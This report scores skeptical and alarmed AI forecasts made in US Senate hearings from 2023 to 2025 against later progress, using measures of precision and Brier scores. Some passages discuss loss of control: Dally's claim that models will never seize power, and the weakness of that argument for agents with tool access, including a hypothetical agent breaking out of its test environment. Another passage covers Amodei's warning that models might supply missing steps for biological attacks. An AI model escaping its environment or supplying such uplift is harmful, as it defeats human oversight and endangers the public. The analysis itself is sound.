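# Skeptical AI Forecasts in Congressional Testimony, Checked Against Progress from 2023 to 2025

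## How to score a forecast made in testimony

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM; and Gary Marcus, professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, who had long challenged the prevailing approach to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, two months earlier. A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He said the hearing was the first in a series.

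In that year's hearings, several witnesses told Congress that language models were unreliable, that human-level AI was far off, or that fears of losing control of AI belonged in fiction. A "skeptical witness" is anyone who said AI was less capable, less reliable or less likely to escape control than others claimed, and a "warning witness" is anyone who said AI could soon cause catastrophe. These labels fit some people badly, such as Marcus, who expressed both doubts about the technology and fear of it in the same opening statement.

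Enough time has passed to compare what both groups said with what happened. The comparison is difficult, mostly because people who testify to Congress rarely try to make forecasts that others could check three years later.

### Descriptions, forecasts, warnings and advice

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the printed record of a hearing that lasted nearly three hours. The witnesses moved between describing the present, forecasting, warning and giving advice, sometimes from one sentence to the next. Marcus was describing the present when he said, "We have systems that hallucinate things." (A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented court case.) He immediately went on to forecast that these systems would hallucinate medical advice.

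Altman's plainest forecast was that GPT-4 "will, I think, entirely automate away some jobs." His warning that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" is conditional, so a decade without an accident would not count against it. Montgomery mostly gave policy advice. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules for the technology itself.

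Advice cannot come true the way a forecast can, but it often rests on an unstated forecast. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that his reason was the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not what models could do in 2023. AGI means AI that matches people across most mental work, though witnesses used the term all year without an agreed test for it. Anyone who wants to score Altman's advice has to infer the forecast behind it first, and so supplies part of the prediction being scored.

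A true description of current AI systems earns no credit as a forecast, even if it remains true for years, because the speaker took no risk of being wrong about the future. For example, the witnesses who told Congress in May 2023 that chatbots made things up were right, but Blumenthal had already said so from the chair, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could have confirmed it. To earn credit for a forecast, a witness had to say that the problem would continue.

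Some phrases can be read as either descriptions or forecasts. Marcus spoke of the "inherent unreliability of current systems", where "inherent" suggests that the flaw will persist but "current" limits the claim to the models of the day. The fairest rule seems to be to hold witnesses to the narrower reading, so that they get neither blame nor credit for forecasts they did not make.

This report also separates what witnesses say on the record, which in the Judiciary Committee is under oath, from what they publish in essays, books and posts. Marcus told the senators that before GPT-4 came out, he had written an essay predicting that it would hallucinate. That may well have been a good forecast, but he made it to his readers, and the outcome was known by the time he told Congress about it.

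### What vague words leave open

None of the three witnesses gave a numerical probability in the oral session, and they gave few dates. Altman's statement that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 "in the next 6 months" was among the most definite about timing. Marcus said that AGI was "not that close", while Altman said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far". Both men could claim to have been right if AGI arrived in 2038 and much stronger systems came well before it, even though their statements sound opposed.

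Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent decades measuring how well experts predict politics, observed in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that pundits leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood. He called such vagueness "an essential survival skill" in a world that keeps surprising them. Congressional witnesses deserve a more charitable explanation, since they had seven-minute rounds of questions from senators who wanted to know what law to write. But their vague forecasts are just as hard to score.

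A vague phrase can hide wide disagreement about the odds, even among the people who agreed on it. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recounted what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the agency's journal. The head of the State Department's policy staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the man, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had argued over the text line by line and approved the wording with him. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

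Kent tried to fix this with a table in which "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6; "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take 12; and "probably not" meant 30 percent, give or take 10. He wanted to reserve "possible" for matters on which nobody could put odds, and to ban phrases like "distinct possibility". Some colleagues objected that he was giving language false precision, and the table never became official usage.

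Later work suggests that the problem is general. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed usage in intelligence work and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, with much disagreement elsewhere. Mauboussin and Mauboussin, in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, got similar results from a larger group outside intelligence and science. The ranges in Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, are startlingly wide:

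| Phrase | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|
| "it could happen" | 2% to 56% |
| "maybe" | 31% to 69% |
| "it's a real possibility" | 22% to 89% |
| "it's probable" | 55% to 90% |

Even "likely," which looks safer than most of these, is used more loosely in ordinary speech than on official scales, where it applies only to chances above 60 percent. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people call the most typical value of a quantity likely even if its probability is low. This matters for AI forecasts because many are about quantities such as years. A witness who calls 2040 a likely year for AGI might mean only that 2040 seems a better guess than 2035 or 2050, and might give it a chance well below half.

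Misreadings of this kind can have serious consequences. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes one that preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the odds to be favorable.

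All this research concerns words for probability. Phrases like "not that close" are arguably worse, because they are vague about both the date and the probability, and they have no equivalent of Kent's table.

### A test of precision

To compare witnesses fairly, it helps to separate how much a claim commits its speaker to from whether it came true. The measure of precision used here counts how many of five things a claim states:

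- the subject, meaning the system, company or event that the claim is about
- a measure, meaning what one would observe or count
- a threshold, meaning how much of it would make the claim true
- a date by which it should happen
- a probability

The test is original to this report, and nobody has validated it. One could reasonably dispute giving its five parts equal weight. The choice of parts is less arbitrary, because it follows Tetlock, who says that forecasting tournaments can keep score because they make people attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames. The test splits "well-defined outcome" into subject, measure and threshold. For a yes-or-no event, such as a company starting to train a model, the event itself serves as both the measure and the threshold.

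Applied to a few lines from 16 May, the test gives the following.

| Statement | Subject | Measure | Threshold | Date | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the US newspapers of two decades earlier will be gone by 2025 (Senator Klobuchar, citing a study) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| OpenAI has no plans to train GPT-5 in the next 6 months (Altman) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 4 |
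| GPT-4 will entirely automate away some jobs (Altman) | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| AGI is "not that close" (Marcus) | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |

One of the two most precise lines came from a senator and concerned newspapers. Altman's line about GPT-5 reports an intention, so it works as a forecast only if one assumes that OpenAI would stick to its plans. His line about jobs gets no mark for a threshold because "some" could mean almost any number.

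Precision makes a claim easier to settle, but a claim that states all five things can still be badly wrong, and a loose claim can turn out to be wise. A claim is resolvable if it is specific enough that people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it came true. The total is only a rough guide to resolvability, because a claim with no probability can still be resolvable, while a claim with no measure almost never is.

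The complaint that AI agents are unreliable illustrates the difference. An agent is a language model given tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and left to carry out a task of many steps. In May 2023 the example people had in mind was Auto-GPT, an open-source program that frightened Marcus because it could reach the internet and write code. "Agents will stay unreliable" specifies little beyond its subject. A version with all five parts might read: "There is an 80 percent chance that on 31 December 2025 no agent can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person eight hours." The measure here is the agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A skeptic and an enthusiast could both accept this sentence as a fair bet, though no witness could be expected to talk like this off the cuff, and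 the measure was hardly in use in 2023.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once forecasts have probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is whether things that a person calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. Judging calibration requires many forecasts. As Friedman and colleagues point out, if an analyst gives a candidate a 70 percent chance and the candidate loses, it is hard to say how much was poor judgment and how much was bad luck. Most witnesses made a handful of forecasts at best, so any estimate of one witness's calibration will be unreliable, and estimates for a group will be only somewhat more reliable.

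The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure.)

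Because errors are squared, a witness gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If she says 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. It worsens to 0.30 if she claims certainty to impress the committee, and to 0.25 if she says 50 percent to avoid blame.

Forecasts score worse when they are expressed in words instead of numbers, and the loss is larger when the words distinguish fewer levels of probability. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the level of detail that a vague expression conveys and recomputed the Brier scores. Rounding to two levels, roughly what "we judge that" communicates, made the average score 31 percent worse. Rounding to three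 levels, like low, medium and high confidence, made it about 12 percent worse. Rounding to the seven-step scale of phrases that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use made it under 1 percent worse for forecasters as a whole, but about 6 percent worse for the most accurate ones.

A witness can therefore be nearly as informative with a word from an agreed scale as with an exact probability. Information is mainly lost when the wording shows, at most, whether the speaker puts the probability above or below 50%. This result may not apply to testimony, because the average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed. Forecasts about AI often look years ahead, and it is unclear whether fine distinctions in probability mean anything that far ahead.

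When a witness at the 2023 hearings gave no probability, the scorer has to assign one before computing a Brier score, and that choice can outweigh every other factor in the score. If a witness called an outcome "likely" and it didn't happen, the penalty is 0.36 if the scorer reads "likely" as 60 percent and 0.81 if the scorer reads it as 90 percent.

### Verdicts and dates

Each claim that amounts to a forecast gets one of five verdicts.

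- Borne out: the evidence available on the scoring date fits the claim as the witness stated it.
- Partly borne out: the claim has separable parts and only some of them hold, or it holds for some systems or tasks and fails for others.
- Wrong: the evidence contradicts the claim.
- Not yet due: the claim refers to a time after the scoring date, and nothing has settled it early.
- Not resolvable: informed people could look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether the claim came true, because of how the witness worded it.

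A conditional warning can receive one of the first three verdicts only if its condition has been met. If a witness says that unregulated AI will lead to some harm and Congress then regulates it, we can't judge the forecast by the absence of that harm.

The "not yet due" category affects skeptical and catastrophic forecasts differently. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be proved right early, but it cannot be proved wrong until 2030. The reverse is true of a forecast that something will not happen before 2030. Skeptical claims about AI tend to take the second form and catastrophic ones the first, so an early count of "wrong" verdicts will tend to be biased against the skeptics unless it allows for this.

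The scoring date is 31 December 2025, a little over two and a half years after the May hearing. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe two common defenses of failed forecasts: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Anyone in the AI debate can use either. A witness who warned about AI can always ask for another year, and a skeptic can say that a machine that passes some test has almost, but not really, done the thing in question. Setting one date for all the witnesses rules out appeals for more time. It does little about claims that something almost happened, which the threshold is meant to address.

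Any single cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, and AI has moved fast enough for a few months to matter. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer, appeared between the hearing and the scoring date. The first in wide use was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. If the scoring date had been August 2024, some claims about what language models could not do would have looked considerably stronger. Each verdict therefore gets a second reading, set for December 2026, to check whether later evidence changes it. That reading is provisional because its evidence currently runs only to early October 2026.

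The later reading does not replace the score. If a witness said that something would not happen by the end of 2025, and it happened in March 2026, the forecast was narrowly correct. If the witness said only that it was a long way off, that timing counts against the claim, and how much depends on how one interprets "a long way".

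## What the skeptical witnesses told Congress

Between May and September 2023, three scientists gave Senate committees reasons to doubt how capable AI was, or how likely it was to escape control. Gary Marcus testified on 16 May and answered follow-up questions on 13 June in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified before the same subcommittee as Marcus on 12 September and submitted a longer written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023). A week later Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, testified before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023).

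Their main claims about capability, timing and control were these:

| Date in 2023 | Witness | Words | Kind of claim | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Marcus | "the inherent unreliability of current systems" | description | none |
| 16 May | Marcus | "They're going to hallucinate medical advice." | forecast | none |
| 16 May | Marcus | "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence" | description with an implied forecast | none, but see "maybe let's say it's 50 years" |
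| 16 May | Marcus | "In 20 years, people will laugh at this" | forecast | 2043 |
| 16 May | Marcus | Much more self-improvement "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years" | possibility | 2025 to 2043 |
| 16 May | Marcus | Long-term risk: "I don't think that's where we are right now" | description | none |
| 13 June | Marcus | Technology that could reason about human values "is a long way away" | description with an implied forecast | none |
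| 12 September | Dally | "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality" | description with an implied forecast | none |
| 12 September | Dally | "humans will always decide how much decision-making power" to cede | forecast | forever |
| 12 September | Dally | "The AI models will never seize power by themselves." | forecast | forever |
| 19 September | LeCun | Language models have "limited abilities to reason" | description | none |
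| 19 September | LeCun | AI is "quite far from approximating human intelligence" | description | none |

No witness in the table gave a probability. About half the entries describe 2023, and some of these leave the listener to infer something about later years.

The three people discussed here are too small a sample to represent everyone who raised doubts in Washington. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, testified to the House Science Committee on 18 October 2023. She is known for objecting to the term "AI" itself, but that objection is about what the word implies and can't be checked against later models, so it should not count as a forecast. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google research scientist, appeared before the Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, on a panel that Hendrix (2024) lists in full in *Transcript*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur,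 submitted his views to the Senate's AI Insight Forum in December 2023. The forum was a series of meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer hosted, and submissions to it are not testimony.

Two of the three witnesses in the table also worked for companies with a large stake in how Congress regulated AI. Any pattern in their testimony may reflect whom the committees invited more than what skeptical researchers believed.

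### Marcus on reliability

In testimony printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Marcus introduced himself as "someone who genuinely loves AI but who is increasingly worried". His examples mostly involved fluent text that was false or harmful. A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another system, available to millions of children, had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man.

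Anecdotes like these show that a failure can happen, but they are little evidence of how often it does. Marcus's argument about measurement was better. Blumenthal had asked whether independent laboratories could give AI models something like nutrition labels. Marcus liked the idea but said the biggest scientific challenge was understanding how the models generalize, meaning what they have memorized and what they can do that is new.

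If a model passes a medical exam whose questions and answers were in its training text, it may have memorized them, and its score then tells us little about how it would handle a patient whose case nobody has written up. OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, so outsiders could not tell whether the model was recalling answers or working them out. The argument holds even if the models are good, as long as nobody outside the company can tell how well they do on unfamiliar problems, and that seems to have been true in May 2023.

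Altman had just told Blumenthal that the models were becoming more accurate and that users knew to check their output. Marcus did not dispute that accuracy was improving, but he complained that the public had no independent way to see it.

When Senator Hirono asked what counted as a harmful request, Marcus said that developers collect examples people have labeled as harmful, and the system judges whether a new case resembles them. The system can therefore miss a request that is harmful in a way nobody thought to label. Marcus wanted AI that understood harm in general, which he told Hirono "may require new technology".

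Marcus was firmer in his written answers in June. When a senator asked about the safety of teenagers, he replied that he did not see how current technology could fully avoid giving them dangerous advice, short of keeping people under a certain age off it. He thought future systems that could reason about human values might be more trustworthy, but that they were far off, and he called generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) "not a good substrate" for building them.

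That is probably the most committed technical claim Marcus made to Congress, because he named an approach and said it was the wrong one for a particular job. It would still be hard to settle, because he did not offer a test for whether a system is reasoning about values. If a chatbot discussed a moral dilemma sensibly, one observer might think it was, but Marcus could answer that it was "simply regurgitating statistics with little comprehension", as he put it in the same document.

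Late in the May hearing, Blumenthal asked which uses of AI deserved a ban or especially strict rules. Marcus raised medical advice, saying that some of it would be good and some bad. Taken literally, this is a very weak forecast, since one invented drug interaction would make him right. But he used it to argue for "really tight regulation", so he presumably meant that errors would be common enough to hurt patients. Measured error rates can test that stronger claim, though he didn't state it. He also worried about people using chatbots as "ersatz therapists", which was a claim about human behavior as much as about the technology.

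### Marcus on when human-level AI would arrive

Marcus made his remarks about AGI in an answer about jobs, after Blumenthal called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare. Marcus said that new technologies had always brought new jobs in the past, but that he expected this one to be different eventually. He said he didn't think anybody knew whether that would take 10 years or 100. In the long run, he said, AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs, but AGI was not that close.

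The figure of 50 years appeared a few sentences later, as an aside in a remark about the effect of AGI on labor. I think it is best read as a loose central guess with enormous margins on both sides. It would be unfair to quote it as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2073, because "Maybe let's say" introduces a supposition, and he had just said that nobody could tell 10 years from 100 where jobs were concerned. But someone who thought AGI might well be five years away probably wouldn't have picked 50 as his example.

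Marcus left the timing of self-improving AI even more open. He told Senator Booker that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", because nobody yet had machines that were self-aware or could really improve themselves. When Blumenthal later asked how soon such systems might come, Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, since nobody really understands what it is. He said current systems already showed a modest amount of self-improvement, and a lot more might arrive in 2 years or in 20, because it depended on "basic paradigms that haven't been invented yet".

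Two years from the hearing was May 2025, seven months before the scoring date. So a witness now remembered for his doubts told senators that a capability central to many fears about AI might arrive before the end of the next Congress. His range was arguably the honest answer, but it is hard to score because almost any outcome would fit it.

He raised long-term risk himself, complaining that the hearing had "hardly talked at all" about it. He said such risk did not describe the present situation, but that regulators would need to plan for it as machines gained a "larger footprint on the world". Earlier he had told Senator Kennedy that AI safety research should cover both the short term and the long term.

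### Why a skeptic was frightened

Marcus thought the new systems worked badly, but he also saw them as dangerous. He compared them to bulls in a china shop: "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control".

Much of Marcus's worry was about scale. He objected to companies giving an unreliable program to 100 million people before any outsider had examined it. He had no objection to research or to small releases, since an unreliable program with a thousand users does limited damage. A company that started with a million users, or ten million, might find the problems in time to "close the barn doors before the horses leave". He therefore asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, and for an agency with the power to recall products afterwards.

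Auto-GPT also alarmed Marcus. OpenAI had released plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services, and within weeks someone had taken advantage of this to build Auto-GPT. Marcus said this "may well have drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences". Later in the hearing, he asked whether anyone wanted such tools to be able to order equipment or chemicals.

Marcus's warnings about misuse are in some tension with his doubts about capability. Unreliable systems can still flood the internet with false stories, because a propagandist can discard the bad ones and post the rest. But an agent that loses its way after a few steps will usually fail at a long cyberattack, just as it fails at office work. Marcus did not separate these cases in his 16 May testimony. If agents had stayed too clumsy to finish anything, that would have supported his doubts but made his fear of Auto-GPT look overdone,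 so a scorer should not automatically give him full credit for both.

Marcus had signed the pause letter, which called for a six-month halt to work on systems beyond GPT-4 and which he said about 27,000 people had signed. When Senator Hawley described it as a moratorium on all further AI development, Marcus corrected him, saying the signers wanted to stop only "a very specific thing", systems like GPT-5, and supported more research on trustworthy AI. But when Hawley pressed him, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he favored a moratorium on large-scale deployment until companies could make a good case for safety. He agreed with Booker that nobody was going to pause, and said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were.

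Marcus said he turned to policy because of how Microsoft handled Sydney, a chatbot it released in early 2023. Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Marcus had expected hallucinations. But two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, had been withdrawn after they misbehaved, and he assumed Microsoft would withdraw Sydney for a while too. When it didn't, he largely stopped writing about technical questions in mid-February and told himself, "I need to work on policy. This is frightening."

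He was alarmed in May because he had come to expect less care from companies in handling AI, not because he thought AI was more capable than he had before. His doubts and his warnings can therefore be scored separately without accusing him of inconsistency, and the warnings should be tested like anyone else's. He was also more confident about harm than about timing. He said that the systems "can and will" produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale, that outsiders would use them to affect elections, and that AI-targeted advertising was "definitely going to come".

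### Did Marcus forecast a plateau?

Marcus did not tell Congress in his spoken testimony or his answers of 13 June that language models would soon stop improving, although he has a reputation for predicting this.

Marcus's remarks about the future on 16 May point mildly the other way. He called the AI of the day "just a small sampling of the AI that we will build". Borrowing Senator Durbin's joke about the phones in *Seinfeld*, he said that in 20 years people would look back and say that the AI of 2023 "couldn't really do planning" and that "Its reasoning abilities were limited." The comparison only works if later systems have largely overcome those failings, so he was forecasting substantial progress in reliability, planning and reasoning by 2043. He did not say how much of that progress would come early or whether language models would produce it.

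A few of his other remarks come closer to predicting a plateau. He told Kennedy that the government should fund work on trustworthy models, and that making models bigger was merely "the popular thing to do". He told Booker that he wanted less effort spent on "just making a bigger version of something we already know to be unreliable".

Marcus told the senators something close to "a bigger model will still be unreliable". He did not tell them that progress in general would stop. Someone could expect GPT-5 to write better code than GPT-4 and pass harder exams, but still invent court cases.

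In his June answers, Marcus proposed that after perhaps three years the law should bar AI systems from using copyrighted material unless they could identify and pay the sources of their output. He acknowledged that no system could yet do this. The proposal makes most sense if he thought developers might build such a system in about that time, although he seems to have had in mind a new generation of software rather than larger versions of ChatGPT.

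The closest thing to a plateau forecast that the senators received was an attached essay by Gary Marcus, *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (2022). The essay, posted on Christmas Day, made seven "dark predictions", most of them about GPT-4 itself. Marcus expected the model to make stupid errors that were hard to anticipate, reason unreliably about the physical and psychological world, and hallucinate often. He also predicted that programmers would not be able to connect it dependably to other software, and that it would not amount to general intelligence.

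In his seventh prediction, he looked much further ahead. He wrote that building ever bigger models "will prove useful, but only to a point", and that trustworthy general AI would come from systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. He predicted that within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would move from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques.

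"Only to a point" could mean that the gains from scaling would stop, or that they would continue without ever producing an AI that people could trust. The rest of the essay favors the second meaning, since Marcus guaranteed that GPT-4 would blow minds and conceded that "bigger in many ways means better". Still, a reader could reasonably have come away expecting a plateau.

In his spoken testimony, Marcus told Booker that he had foreseen the hallucinations and the trouble with physical and psychological reasoning, but he did not mention the essay's prediction about scaling. That prediction therefore belongs with his published work, as do his later forecasts. These include his judgment in early 2025, in a list of new predictions, that the seventh was "still pending" (Marcus, 2025).

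Marcus's reputation for predicting a plateau probably comes mostly from his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", whose title sounds like such a forecast. He returned to the essay after GPT-4's release, in a post that Communications of the ACM republished. He called GPT-4 both amazing and a failure. He wrote that it did "astonishingly well" on law school and graduate school admission tests but had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability that he had described a year earlier. He was still claiming that only some abilities had stalled, so a test of his claim should assess reliability separately from general performance.

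### Dally on control

Dally, who had led Stanford's computer science department before he joined Nvidia in 2009, doubted that AI could escape human control. His skepticism had little to do with how capable it would become. He expected AI to transform medicine, education and business, and his written statement makes many optimistic forecasts about all three.

Dally's written argument starts from the idea that AI is "a software program, not a nuclear reactor". He wrote that developers choose a task for a model and train it to perform that task. The program then stays where they put it and can affect only what they connect its outputs to. A model that answers questions may be able to explain how to fly an aircraft, but it cannot take one over. People therefore decide how much power any model has, and they can keep a human in the loop wherever they like.

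Dally's argument is better than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. Much of the popular worry about AI leaves out how a program would gain some means of acting on the world. Dally was right that a text generator cannot switch off a power grid it has no connection to.

He also conceded that frontier models, which he defined as a coming generation of gigantic systems that would vastly exceed anything available in 2023, might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". He wrote that developers should not release them until they were safe, accurate and reliable. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that an AI "can do only what we train it to do", because if training can produce abilities that nobody intended and nobody can easily find, people do not fully choose what a model can do.

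Dally seems to have seen the difficulty, because he said that we might fail to predict everything a model would do but that its construction and connections would limit it anyway. His case for control therefore rests mainly on what the model is connected to. That case is strong for a chatbot that only displays text, but weaker for an agent with a browser, a password and permission to run code, since the person who grants that access may not know what the model will do with it. Four months earlier, Marcus had described Auto-GPT to the same subcommittee as an example of someone giving a model this kind of access.

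The claim that humans "will always decide" how much power to cede is ambiguous for the same reason. It might mean only that somebody gave each AI system whatever access it has, which would be true even in a catastrophe, as long as a human had set up the server. Or it might mean that people will keep effective control, so that AI systems stay within the limits we intend. The second reading is the fairer one to test, because evidence could count against it and because only that reading would reassure a senator.

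His riskiest forecast is that models will never seize power "by themselves". Because he said "never", one clear counterexample would refute the forecast, and a year without one can't confirm it. But a counterexample would have to be serious enough to count as seizing power. If an agent broke into a computer outside its test environment, that would count against his account of how connections limit a model, but few people would call it a seizure of power.

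Dally was talking about uncontrollable AGI and did not claim that every narrower autonomous system would behave as intended, so an accident with a self-driving car would not count against his claim. He accepted that AI products carried risks and favored licensing in high-risk sectors such as medicine and finance.

Dally's spoken version was shorter. In the text published by Miller (2023) in *Transcript*, his opening remarks repeated the lines about science fiction and about humans always deciding, but left out the sentence about never seizing power. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, spoke next and also mentioned science fiction, but he wanted Congress to make sure that the threats people worried about "remain part of science fiction and don't become a new reality". He proposed safety brakes for any AI that controlled critical infrastructure, comparing them to the circuit breakers in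 a house.

Dally treated human control as inherent in software, while Smith treated it as something people would have to engineer and the law would have to require. Both men represented companies that stood to gain from AI, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the difference. It is still some reason for caution about Dally's confidence, because Nvidia sold the processors on which much of the industry ran. He also argued that no nation or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development, a position that suited Nvidia's interests.

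### LeCun on human intelligence

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. His written statement is the most restrained of the three. Most of it concerns Meta's policies and the benefits of open-source AI, which developers share for others to inspect and build on, and only one paragraph deals with what language models cannot do.

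He began that paragraph by admitting that people in the field, "including me, have been surprised by how well LLMs [large language models] have worked". He then gave two reasons for restraint. The models could reason only to a limited extent, though reasoning is a large part of human intelligence, and their fluency might lead people to credit them with an intelligence they did not have.

To show how far AI was from human intelligence, LeCun said that a child can readily learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, while AI had not produced a domestic robot that could match this. The example is good because it looks beyond exams and essays, where language models look most capable. However, it also shifts the subject somewhat toward physical skills. A system might do most kinds of office work and still be very bad at clearing a table, and LeCun did not say whether he would call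 such a system close to human intelligence.

He was describing AI in 2023, and qualified his judgment with "As the technology exists today". He never said how long the gap would last or whether larger language models could close it. "Quite far" describes the size of the gap in ability, and a field can close a large gap quickly. Under the rule that holds witnesses to the narrower reading, he made no forecast about human-level AI in this statement. Later progress in reasoning can show how long his description stayed accurate, but not that it was wrong in September 2023.

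He helped invent the methods behind language models, yet he admitted that their performance had surprised him. That gave him good reason not to predict when they would reach further milestones, and judging by his statement, he seems to have known it.

He wrote that people would use AI for bad ends, as they had used earlier technologies, and he mentioned phishing and misinformation. He did not mention machines escaping human control, so his statement doesn't support grouping him with Dally on that question.

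The predictions he did make were about openness. He wrote that with open sharing, AI would progress "faster, more reliably, and more securely", and that the United States could improve its models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. He recommended openness only for "current" tools and added that not every model should be open. This recommendation probably depended in part on his view that the systems of 2023 were far from human intelligence, though he did not make that connection for the committee.

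## What the witnesses who warned of catastrophe predicted, and how it turned out

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after hearing Marcus and Altman, Blumenthal's subcommittee took sworn testimony from three people who feared that AI would soon be too capable. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and had worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves.

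The table lists their main forecasts, two remarks Altman made in May, and one forecast by William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who testified in September 2024.

| Witness | Forecast | Falls due | Verdict on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A "substantial risk" that AI will supply all the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack, without guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | partly borne out |
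| Bengio | Human-level AI could come within two decades, possibly within a few years | 2043 | not yet due |
| Bengio | Loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years" | no date | not resolvable |
| Russell | More data and computing power are unlikely by themselves to lead to AGI | no date | not resolvable |
| Russell | AI will end up producing most US economic output | no date | not yet due |
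| Altman | AGI "may take a long time" | no date | not resolvable |
| Altman | More capable systems are "maybe not super far" | no date | not resolvable |
| Saunders | AGI is plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 | not yet due |

Only Amodei's window has closed since the scoring date, and his verdict stays the same.

### Three versions of Amodei's forecast

Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI models could supply it. Amodei told the senators that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". His forecast was about what would happen as the models improved.

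Amodei (2023) worded his warning most carefully in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". This, he wrote, "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

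In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he kept the extrapolation and the substantial risk but did not mention guardrails. He also described the consequence more definitely, saying AI would fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". That is a stronger claim than saying more actors would have the technical capability for an attack, though he may just have been cutting six pages down to a few minutes.

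Amodei was even less precise under questioning. He told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". He told Hawley that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, longer than it would take for "some of these very scary applications" to appear. When Hawley asked near the end what Congress should do first, he said, "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." Without restraints on what people could do with AI by then, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time".

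The rule of holding witnesses to the narrower reading favors using the written version. Counted from the day of the hearing, that version's window ran from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026, so the scoring date fell about five months into it.

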